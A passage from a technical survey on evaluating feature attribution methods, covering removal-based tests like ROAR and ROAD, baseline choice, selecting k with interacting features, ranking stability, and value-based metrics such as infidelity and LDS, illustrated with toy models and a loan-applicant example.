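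Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, tested how much the pattern of selected pixels alone reveals about an image's class. They trained networks on black-and-white masks that showed only which pixels an attribution method had selected. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

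To hide the pattern, they fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. With this filling, rankings from removing the most important pixels first agreed better with rankings from removing the least important first, and the rank correlation rose from about zero to 0.59.

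Retraining then made little difference. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.86 and 0.95 for the two orders of removal, up from 0.14 and 0.05 when a fixed colour replaced the removed features. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining in their test, ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 42 seconds with ROAD and about 100 minutes with ROAR.

The shape of the removed region can affect both tests in another way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed one by one, but only 28% when a single rectangle of the same size was removed. The rectangle looks like a far better attribution because removing it lowers accuracy more, even though neither method used any information about the model.

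Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps, which makes the selected pixels clump together. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it could make the map more accurate by averaging out noise. These results alone therefore don't show that the improved scores are wrong. Averaging out noise can't explain the random rectangle's score, however. The rectangle's result also suggests that clumping may help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

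#### Negative attributions left behind

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) explain ROAR's surprising results differently. ROAR removes the features with the highest signed values, so features with large negative values, which can be highly informative, stay in the image.

Suppose a pen stroke appears in 30 of 100 images of class A and 70 of 100 images of class B. It is evidence for B, so it has a positive attribution in images of B and a negative one in images of A. Removing the most positive features erases the stroke from the images of B but leaves it in those of A. An image with the stroke, which had a 70% chance of being in class B before the removal, is now certain to be in class A. The removal has made a moderately useful feature conclusive wherever it still appears, and the retrained network can exploit it.

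Hooker and colleagues' own results partly support this account. Simply squaring the attributions, which discards their signs, moved the basic methods from worse than random to slightly better than random. But the gain was small, so signs can't be the whole reason SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top features instead of removing them, then retraining, so that higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. The extended version of their paper (2025) reports accuracies for three image collections with 10% of the features kept.

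| Accuracy after retraining (%) | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
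| STL10, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |

All three attribution methods do worse than random on every dataset in the removal test, as Hooker and colleagues had found. In the keeping test, all three do better than random, although gradients barely do so on STL10, and Integrated Gradients ranks first on every dataset. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

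The rows are more informative when compared in pairs. The extended version suggests that the features a good method ranks highest should be more useful than those it ranks lowest. Integrated Gradients passes this check on all three datasets. SmoothGrad and plain gradients fail it on CIFAR-10 and STL10, where networks did slightly better with the bottom 10% of features than with the top 10%. A method can therefore score well when the top features are kept even if the bottom ones are just as informative.

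Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation needed, by adjusting the original network instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least computation, KAFT-C, adjusts only the last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training time, it is 100 times faster than full retraining. Leaving the earlier layers unchanged also makes it harder for the network to switch to a redundant feature.

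But those layers have never processed incomplete images. When a random 10% of features were kept on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63% after full retraining, 42% after adjusting the whole network, and 19% after adjusting only the last layer. Guessing would get 10%. So the closer the evaluator stays to the original network, the more of the off-distribution problem comes back.

The evidence that the new tests rank methods correctly is weaker than the evidence that ROAR ranks them incorrectly. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat plain gradients. They count agreement with this order in favour of their tests, although an evaluation is supposed to check whether such expectations are right. Integrated Gradients also has an advantage in these tests because it measures contributions from the same baseline that the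 evaluator uses to remove features.

Integrated Gradients doesn't automatically do well on these tests, though. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the most relevant features and one for removing them. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, where it was hardly better than random. A version that averages over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both networks.

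### What to report

No way of removing features is neutral, and each remedy changes what the evaluation measures. Some researchers avoid altered inputs by comparing similar real examples, and others train a separate model on masked inputs to do the evaluation. Anyone who publishes an ordinary top-k score, though, should say exactly what replaced the removed features. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for attribution methods, in which researchers state the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent. Researchers should state the evaluation's baseline separately, because it can differ from the one the attribution method uses.

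The evaluator should also repeat the test with at least one contrasting baseline. For images, a fixed colour and a fill based on neighbouring pixels make a better pair than black and dark grey, which are too similar to reveal much. The fixed colour removes more information, while the fill stays closer to the data. If one of the attribution methods uses its own baseline, the second test should use a different one.

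For the refused loan applicant, gradient times input ranks income first by absolute value, and SHAP ranks missed payments first. Setting the top feature to zero changes her log-odds by 3.0 for gradient times input and 1.6 for SHAP. Setting it to the average applicant's value instead changes her log-odds by 0.5 for gradient times input and 1.2 for SHAP. Each method does better when the evaluator removes features in the way that method assumes.

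An evaluator who tried both baselines should therefore report that the ranking reversed, rather than average the two results to pick a winner. The bank can still choose between the explanations by asking what the applicant wants to know. If she wants to know why she did worse than a typical applicant, the relevant test is the one that uses the average as its baseline, not the one that uses zeros.

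If the ranking stays the same when the baseline changes, the result is stronger, but the baselines may share a fault, as they seem to in the insertion test. Reporting the score for randomly chosen features under each baseline helps detect this. When removing random features reduces a network's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%, the test mostly measures how the network reacts to damaged images.

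## Choosing k when features overlap or act together

Even after evaluators agree on a baseline, the choice of k can change which attribution scores best. In a model that only adds up its features' contributions, ranking features from largest to smallest contribution is best at every k. When features overlap or act together, there may be no order that is best at every k.

Two small models show this. In both, all three features equal 1 and the baseline is zero.

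OR: s(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃

AND: s(x) = x₁ × x₂ + 0.3x₃

In the OR model, x₁ and x₂ overlap because either one is enough for a full point. Two mentions of "awful" in a film review might work this way. In the AND model, they count only when both are present, like "not" and "good".

Both models score 1.3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Both also have Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), because x₁ and x₂ each get half of the full point.

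Suppose another method gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.6), which puts x₃ first and x₁ second. The table compares the two attributions. The tie between x₁ and x₂ doesn't affect the Shapley scores, since both models treat these features alike.

| | k = 1: Shapley values | k = 1: x₃ first | k = 2: Shapley values | k = 2: x₃ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
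| OR, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| AND, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| AND, sufficiency (lower is better) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The winning attribution changes between k = 1 and k = 2 in every row. In the OR model, removing x₁ alone changes nothing because x₂ still supplies the point, so the attribution that puts x₃ first wins on comprehensiveness at k = 1. At k = 2 the Shapley values win because their top two features are x₁ and x₂, so both are removed. In the AND model, keeping x₁ alone gives a score of 0 and keeping x₃ alone gives 0.3, so the attribution that puts x₃ first wins on sufficiency at k = 1, but it loses at k = 2.

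### When no ranking is best at every k

Møller and colleagues state a condition under which one ranking is enough. Let Tₙ be the set of n features that best preserves the model's output when the evaluator keeps only those features. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is that each best set lies inside the next:

Tₙ ⊂ Tₙ₊₁ for every n

If this holds, ranking the features in the order they enter these sets gives the best set of every size and the largest possible area under the insertion curve.

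The AND model violates the condition because its best single feature to keep is x₃, but its best pair is x₁ and x₂. The OR model satisfies it, since x₁ is a best single feature and x₁ with x₃ is a best pair. When features are removed instead of kept, the AND model satisfies the condition and the OR model violates it. In the OR model, removing x₃ does the most damage at k = 1, but removing x₁ and x₂ does the most at k = 2, so no removal order is best at both.

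Statisticians faced this problem long before feature attribution, when choosing which measurements to use to distinguish two hypotheses. In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) proved that sets of measurements can rank in almost any order by error rate, even when the measurements are normally distributed. The only restriction is that adding a measurement never makes a set worse. No known procedure that picks measurements one at a time is therefore guaranteed to find the best k. Checking every set is rarely practical, since 50 features have about 10 billion subsets of size 10.

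*PhaseWin* (2026), which describes a search algorithm for image attributions, reports that in image classifiers some regions provide overlapping evidence while others become informative only in combination. It also suggests a way to detect features that act together. The evaluator builds up the input greedily, at each step adding the feature that raises the score most. If features only overlap, each step adds no more than the one before. In the AND model the steps add 0.3, 0 and 1.0, and the increase at the third step shows that some features act together.

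However, the best sets may not be nested even when the curve has no jumps. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is the number of different details visible, out of six. Region A shows details 2 to 5, region B shows 1 to 3, and region C shows 4 to 6. A is the best single region, with four details, but B and C are the best pair, with all six. Adding the regions greedily gives steps of 4, 1 and 1, with no jump.

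Møller and colleagues consider the nesting condition unrealistic for many real models. They argue that anyone who presents a single attribution map implicitly assumes this condition, and that without it each k needs its own map. Their argument holds if readers use the map to pick the best k features, but it doesn't apply to every map. The Shapley values of the AND model, for example, are correct averages, but the top feature isn't guaranteed to be the best one to keep alone.

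Another remedy is to attribute the score to groups of features. In the AND model, adding x₁ or x₂ alone changes the score by 0 and adding both changes it by 1, so no separate contributions for x₁ and x₂ can match all three effects. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2023) proves that this kind of error is unavoidable for some functions with products of features, and in the paper's calculations the error grew exponentially with the number of features. Groups can remove this error completely. In the AND model, giving 1 point to the pair {x₁, x₂} and 0.3 to x₃ matches every possible insertion. But the number of possible groups also grows exponentially, so the method has to find a few useful ones.

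### A fixed k or a different k for each input

Many evaluators fix one k for a whole dataset, often the average number of words that people marked as evidence. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that choosing k is tricky without such annotations.

If k is fixed, two methods will also share more words by chance in short texts than in long ones. If each picked 4 words at random, they would share 2 on average in an 8-word sentence but only 0.4 in a 40-word one. Someone measuring agreement between methods could mistake this effect of length for real agreement.

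Using a fixed percentage of the words solves only part of the problem. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) varied the percentage in four datasets. In the two with short texts, which averaged 18 and 36 words or word pieces, its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency changed by similar amounts. In the two with long texts, which averaged 305 and 365, the two metrics behaved differently, and in one of these datasets, comprehensiveness depended little on the percentage removed. Repeated words may be the reason, since removing one mention of a drug from a medical report does little if the name appears again later, as in the OR model.

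In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) instead let k vary with the sentence and the method. They select every word whose attribution is higher than that of both neighbours and above the sentence's average. If the words in a sentence have attributions of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, this selects the second and fifth words. An ordinary top-2 set would contain the second and third, which may belong to the same phrase.

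They tested the idea with six attribution methods on a language model that predicts how one sentence relates to another. Their agreement measure scores each selected word by the share of methods that selected it, then averages the scores. Two methods with no words in common score 0.5, and two with identical sets score 1. The new selection mainly helped Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. For gradient times input, summed agreement with the other methods was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1, but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4, the average number of words people marked. The new selection did not improve on fixed values of k above 5.

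These gains are small, and methods can agree and still be wrong about the model. Selecting peaks also depends on the order of the features, which makes sense for words in a sentence. But rearranging the columns of a loan application would change which features are selected.

A rule that works for tabular data is to take the smallest k for which the top k features account for at least a chosen share of the total absolute attribution. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule alongside a fixed k. For the refused loan applicant, SHAP's absolute values are 1.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The top feature accounts for 50% of the total and the top two for 70.8%, so a threshold of 70% gives k = 2. But the top two only just pass this threshold, so a small error in the values could make k = 3. A threshold of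 60% also gives k = 2, with a margin of at least 10 percentage points on either side.

Conti, Daka and their co-authors prove that k rarely changes between runs when such margins are large compared with the variation in the attributions. Their proof assumes that the values vary independently and always add up to 1, but both can be true only if the values never vary. The advice to leave a wide margin is still sensible, but the exact probabilities in the proof aren't reliable.

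This rule also makes a top-k score depend on the sizes of the attribution values, but it doesn't reward accurate values. In the earlier four-feature model, the correct contributions were (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5). With a threshold of 80%, they give k = 2 and a comprehensiveness of 8. A nearly even attribution of (2.6, 2.5, 2.45, 2.45) needs all four features to reach 80%, so its comprehensiveness is 10, the maximum. To compare methods fairly, evaluators have to remove the same number of features for each method, or compare each result with the result of removing random sets of the same size.

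### What an average over k hides

Averaging over k, as the areas under insertion and deletion curves do, avoids choosing a single value. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that the ranking with the best average may not contain the best set of features at a particular k. Its example has the same structure as the AND model, where x₃ is the most predictive single feature but x₁ and x₂ are the most predictive pair.

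In the AND model, keeping the top one, two and three features by Shapley value gives scores of 0, 1 and 1.3, which average 0.77. No order has a higher average. Putting x₃ first gives 0.3, 0.3 and 1.3, which average 0.63, but it is the better order for someone who receives only one feature. Choosing the best set separately for each k would average 0.87, so using a single ranking lowers the average by at least 0.10.

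The average also depends on which values of k go into it. Of the five percentages that DeYoung and colleagues averaged over, three (1%, 5% and 10%) are at or below 10% of the text, so that range makes up 60% of the average. If the values were evenly spaced, it would make up about 10%. In a 20-word sentence, 5% is one word and 1% is a fifth of a word, so depending on how the software rounds, 1% may test the same word as 5% or no words at all.

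If users will see a fixed number of features, the evaluator should report the score at that k. Scores at smaller and larger values show whether the result depends on the choice of k, which an average alone can't show.

### Near-ties and sampling error

A top-k set includes the feature just above the cut-off and excludes the one just below it, even if their values are almost equal. When features are exactly tied, the score can depend on the order in which the software lists them. If the weight of x₃ in the OR model were 0.5 instead of 0.3, all three Shapley values would be 0.5. Comprehensiveness at k = 1 would then be 0 if the software listed x₁ first, but 0.5 if it listed x₃ first.

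When evaluators compare an estimated top-k set with exact Shapley values, they can allow for ties. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) counts any set of k features with the highest possible total Shapley value as correct. *SHAP@k* (2023) also accepts features whose values fall within a chosen margin of the true cut-off. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ have values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, choosing x₁ and x₃ as the top two would pass only with a margin of at least 0.2.

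Kolpaczki and colleagues found that algorithms that estimate all the Shapley values accurately aren't necessarily good at finding the top k, and vice versa. Overall accuracy depends on the error in each value, but the ranking depends on errors in the differences between values. If two estimates are both 0.1 too high, their order is still right. An algorithm for finding the top k can therefore test competing features on the same samples, so that shared errors cancel, and use most of its computation on features near the cut-off.

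Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether more sampling would change the top features. One test checks every feature in a top-k set against every feature outside it. Another works down the ranking and stops at the first position it can't confirm. When the main doubt is between two features with estimated values aᵢ and aⱼ, the number of samples needed for each is about

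n = (z / (aᵢ − aⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of single samples and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If both standard deviations are 1 and the values differ by 0.1, about 770 samples per feature are enough. A difference of 0.01 requires about 77,000, and no number of samples can settle an exact tie.

On a German credit dataset, at an error rate of 5%, Goldwasser and Hooker could not confirm even the top SHAP feature for more than a quarter of the predictions they examined. For LIME, they adapted an existing procedure that selects features one at a time. The adapted procedure kept errors within the chosen rate, but on two of five datasets it could not confirm a top five. A ranking is confirmed when more sampling is unlikely to change it. The test doesn't check whether the baseline was appropriate or whether the top features are the best ones to keep.

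If two features can't be separated, an explanation can present them as tied, in the same tier. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes tiers in which features 1 and 2 have no reliable order but both rank above feature 3. Tiers suit the OR and AND models, where x₁ and x₂ are tied but the top-2 set is still clear.

Evaluators can also measure how many of the top features are ranked reliably. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an attribution method 50 times on the same prediction and measure how much the features' attribution values overlap across runs. Their "k-stability" is the largest k for which the top k features are clearly separated from one another. In tests on four datasets, SHAP usually had higher k-stability than LIME.

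However, their definition of k-stability doesn't compare the last feature in the list with the next one. Suppose the first feature is clearly ahead of the second, but the second and third often swap. K-stability is 2 because the first two are separated from each other, yet the top-2 set keeps changing. Anyone who wants a reliable set would need to stop one feature earlier.

### Real changes after retraining

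Top features can also change because the model has changed, and more sampling won't prevent that. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They reran SHAP on one fixed model with different samples of 100 background cases, which supply the values for missing features, then retrained the model with the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, and resampling caused more on datasets with about 45,000.

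The top features changed in these experiments even though the attribution values hardly did. For one neural network trained on a large credit dataset, two runs of SHAP on the same model and applicant ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons. Summarising the background data as clusters made SHAP much more repeatable, but the top-3 sets often differed substantially from those based on the full training data. The clusters act as a different baseline, so SHAP was consistently estimating a different quantity.

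In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. They found 52 datasets (68%) unstable. Sampling error in SHAP can't explain these changes in order, because the software computes exact values for tree models and the researchers used the same cases each time.

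According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure how often the top feature changed. A flip between the 40th and 41st features would count as much as one at the top. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could flip, which may help explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The rankings covered whole datasets, so they don't show how often the explanation of an individual prediction would change.

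Still, some instability is unavoidable when two features carry the same information. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, one training run may produce the model s = x₁ and another s = x₂. The attributions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), each correct for its own model. Caraker and colleagues prove that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no method can rank both features, match every model, and give the same ranking after retraining.

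One recommendation is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and report a tie when the order is unclear. This helps show which features tend to matter in the data, but it is less useful to an applicant who was refused a loan, because only one of those models made the decision about her. If the bank retrains its model and the main reason for her refusal changes from missed payments to income, both explanations may be correct, and the average could match neither.

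## Testing the attribution values themselves

However carefully an evaluator chooses k, a top-k score can't depend on the attribution values beyond their order. To prove this, replace every value aᵢ with g(aᵢ), where g is any strictly increasing function:

1. aᵢ > aⱼ exactly when g(aᵢ) > g(aⱼ), so the top-k set stays the same for every k.
2. A score computed only from the model and these sets therefore stays the same too.

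In the four-feature model, an order-preserving function turns the correct attribution A = (5, 3, 1.5, 0.5) into B = (9.7, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05), so no top-k score or curve could distinguish them. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang et al., 2023) gives the example of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100), which any deletion test scores equally.

Signs can also change without affecting the score. Adding 2 to each of the refused applicant's SHAP values turns (0.5, 0.4, −0.3, −1.2) into (2.5, 2.4, 1.7, 0.8). The order is the same, but the two features that counted against her now count in her favor. If the evaluator ranks by absolute value instead, flipping the sign of any value leaves the score unchanged.

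Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published measures of faithfulness. Six use an attribution only to choose or order features. The other two, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, use the attribution values themselves.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

An attribution can serve as a forecast, in which the values of the removed features add up to the fall in the score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how wrong such forecasts are on average:

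infidelity = average of [Σᵢ aᵢIᵢ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here I lists how much the evaluator lowers each feature, and the average runs over many choices of I. Lower is better.

In the four-feature model every feature equals 1 and the baseline is zero, so removing a feature lowers it by 1. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5. A predicts all four drops exactly, so its infidelity, measured here as mean squared error, is 0. B predicts a drop of 9.7 for x₁ and almost nothing for the others, and its infidelity is 8.09. C = (3, 5, 1.5, 0.5) is off by 2 points on each of the first two features, and its infidelity is 2.

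B therefore scores better than C on the deletion curve, but its values have four times the error of C's, even though they also sum to the correct total of 10. Averaged over all 16 possible sets of removed features, including those with several features, the errors are again 8.09 for B and 2 for C.

The result depends on which removals the evaluator includes. If the evaluator only removes all the features at once, infidelity compares the sum of the attributions with the total change in the score. This is the additive completeness check, which all three attributions pass, so each gets a perfect 0.

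The formula also takes values per unit of each feature, like gradients, rather than contributions in points. SHAP gives the loan applicant's missed payments −1.2 points, for a difference of 1.5 payments from the average. Using −1.2 directly in the formula would give a predicted change of 1.5 × −1.2 = −1.8 points, so an exact SHAP value would look wrong. The evaluator has to divide the SHAP value by 1.5 first. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

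### Correlating forecasts with results

Other tests check only whether larger forecasts go with larger changes. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness correlation by drawing random sets S of a fixed size and computing

faithfulness correlation = correlation between Σᵢ∈S aᵢ and s(x) − s(x without S)

This is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line. Doubling every value in A would therefore leave its score at 1. So would adding 100 to every value, because all the sets are the same size and every sum would rise by the same amount. The loan applicant's altered list, in which no feature counts against her, would also score 1.

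The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses sets of different sizes and compares only the order of the results:

LDS = rank correlation between Σᵢ∈K aᵢ and s(K alone)

where K is a random set of features to keep. *TRAK* (2023) used this score for a different problem, attributing a model's predictions to its training examples. There, each test required training models on a random subset of the data, and the experiments used 100 subsets with five models for each. For input features, each test takes only one query.

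Adding a constant to every value usually changes the LDS, because it changes the totals of larger sets more. The LDS can therefore penalise some wrong signs that faithfulness correlation misses. But it does little to penalise values of the wrong size, as the four-feature model shows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one feature removed at a time (lower is better) | 0 | 8.09 | 2 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
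| LDS over all 16 sets (higher is better) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.83 |

B scores higher than C on both correlations and is almost perfect on the LDS. It rates x₁ as about 65 times as important as x₂, when the true ratio is less than 2, but its sums still put the 16 sets in nearly the right order. In both the real model and B's sums, every set with x₁ scores at least as high as every set without it. With more features of similar size, exaggerating one would put more sets out of order and lower the LDS further. Still, large errors in the attribution values can have little effect on a test's result, even when its formula uses those values.

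### Removing features in proportion to their values

Another approach is to use each feature's attribution to set how much of that feature to remove. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* proposes soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that do this, partly to avoid the unnatural inputs that removing whole words creates.

The soft versions scale each word's attribution aᵢ to lie between 0 and 1. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and soft sufficiency keeps each of these numbers with probability aᵢ and sets the rest to zero. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each with probability 1 − aᵢ, so it damages the important words most. Averaged over datasets and methods, a method's real scores did better than random ones on soft comprehensiveness in 53% of comparisons, against 39% for the ordinary version.

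This procedure favors attributions with higher values, because they keep more of the text. Giving every word a value of 1 would keep the whole input in the soft sufficiency test, for a perfect score, and remove the whole input in the soft comprehensiveness test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this problem using a later version of the measures on IMDb film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089, which made it look worse than random.

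The correction is to compare methods at the same average probability of keeping a word, π. The evaluator raises each method's m scores to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) × Σᵢ aᵢ^α = π

and repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. Random scores then had the lowest soft sufficiency on IMDb for both of the language models tested. On soft comprehensiveness, though, they still beat all eight attribution methods for one model on SST2, another set of film reviews.

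The paper describes attributions that do well on the corrected test as "well-calibrated probabilities of importance". The four-feature model gives a reason to doubt this. If each feature's probability of being kept is its share of the total attribution, the average probability is 0.25 for all three attributions, and the expected score is 3.65 for A, 4.91 for B and 3.25 for C. The wrong attribution B scores higher than the correct one because, with the average fixed, the best score comes from putting all the probability on the strongest feature. The correction also removes some of the information about the sizes of the attribution values. Squaring every value changes their ratios, but the evaluator's choice of α cancels the change.

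### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues propose two measures that depend on how much attribution goes to useless features. They call a feature predictive if it carries information that the model uses, and define

soundness = attribution given to predictive features / total attribution

completeness = predictive information in features with nonzero attribution / total predictive information

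An attribution that leaves out a useful feature has low "completeness" in this sense, whether or not its values add up to the change in the score.

Soundness can distinguish attributions that a deletion curve can't. If the first feature in the three-feature example is useless, (1, 2, 3) has a soundness of 5/6, or 0.83, and (1, 1.1, 100) has 0.99. But if every feature is useful, both have a soundness of 1. A, B and C also score 1, because every feature in the four-feature model contributes. The definitions also allow only non-negative attributions, so they can't be used to check whether an attribution has the right sign.

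Nobody knows in advance which features are predictive, so Li and colleagues infer it from accuracy. They restore the features with the highest attributions first, across a whole dataset. If a batch of features raises accuracy by less than a small threshold, they count its attribution as misplaced. They assume that a set of features with lower accuracy contains less predictive information, which they conjecture is true for fully trained models.

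This procedure works poorly when features act together. In the earlier AND model, restoring x₁ before x₂ does not change the output, so the procedure would count the attribution of x₁ as misplaced.

### Evidence that sets, signs and sizes come apart

The differences between A, B and C would matter little if real attribution methods that found the right features also got their values right. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested this on synthetic tables with 20 features, only some of which affected the labels. The title refers to a version of gradient times input that filters out gradient directions in which the model's output varied little across the training data.

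The table shows some of the results for two tasks in which five features mattered and 15 were noise. Top-k precision is the share of the true top features that a method found, and the rank correlation covers all 20 features.

| Task and method | Top-k precision | Rank correlation | Attribution on noise features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: LIME | 0.915 | 0.696 | 17.2% |
| Linear: AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.707 | 6.6% |
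| Sparse nonlinear: SHAP | 0.515 | 0.511 | 40.9% |
| Sparse nonlinear: AGOP-IxG | 0.514 | 0.516 | 24.4% |

On both tasks, the best method by top-k precision differs from the best by rank correlation, but the gaps are too small to mean much. On the linear task, they are smaller than the variation between the experiment's four repetitions. The last column provides stronger evidence, because on the nonlinear task SHAP gave noise features a far larger share of its attribution than AGOP-IxG did, even though the two methods found the top features equally well.

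This may not be an error in SHAP, because the reference describes the labelling rule rather than the network. Katakam reports 100% accuracy on the nonlinear training data despite deliberate noise in some of the labels, so the network must have memorised cases, possibly by using the noise features. A method that filters out unusual gradients could then describe the data better while being less accurate about the network. The comparison also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test the signs of the attributions.

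In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested the signs and sizes of attributions separately. Their features were parts of the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than its inputs. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They then trained small classifiers to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers.

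They then increased the activity of each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this moved the model towards the word "wonderful" and away from "awful". The absolute SHAP values gave some indication of which features mattered. Their rank correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The signed values did not indicate the direction of the effect, as their correlations with the signed effects were −0.05 and −0.16, neither of which was distinguishable from zero.

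Part of this failure probably comes from averaging. For the linear classifier, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in the sentence and its average over 100 background sentences. Positive and negative differences nearly cancel when averaged over the 2,000 test sentences, so the sign of the average SHAP value depends largely on chance variation between the two samples. The classifier's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the signed effects.

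SHAP values for individual sentences did somewhat better than the averaged values. For the linear classifier, among features active in the sentence, their correlation with the signed effects of switching features off was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averages. A correlation of 0.14 is still weak, but it doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribed the classifier. SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions changed GPT-2, which may use the same features differently.

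Some important features don't consistently raise or lower the score. *φ-Table* (2025) tests this with a known formula that includes linear features, a symmetric nonlinear feature and features that interact. Ranking the features by average absolute SHAP value put many without a clear direction in the top-k set. If the score rises with the square of x, for example, both large positive and large negative values raise it. A reader who sees only that x is a top feature can't tell whether increasing it would raise the score.

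### Where a top-k score and a value-based score agree

Research on context attribution provides opposing evidence. In this research, the features are the sentences or documents that a user gives a language model along with a question, and the score is the probability of the model's original response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) evaluated attributions using both the LDS and the fall in the log-probability of the response after removing the top k sentences, which is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale.

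Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, applied both tests to four attribution methods, using three language models and three datasets. They report that the two tests rank the methods similarly. TokenShapley came last on both the LDS and the drop from removing one sentence in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B, the two tests gave the same order on every dataset.

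The agreement is weaker among the top-ranked methods. For the two Qwen models, ContextCite always had the best LDS, but AttriBoT always had the largest drop from removing one sentence. For Qwen3-8B on the question-answering dataset TyDi QA, ContextCite had the best LDS, at 0.96, but the smallest drop of the four methods when the evaluators removed the top three sentences. Over all nine combinations, the average rank correlation between the LDS and the one-sentence drop is 0.78, which is moderate agreement given that there are only four methods and one always comes last.

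Trinh and colleagues give a reason to expect the two tests to agree: both remove text and measure the change in the response's probability. Each test also suits a particular method. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing each sentence alone, and the exact values would by definition give the largest possible drop from removing one sentence. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results, which is close to what the LDS measures.

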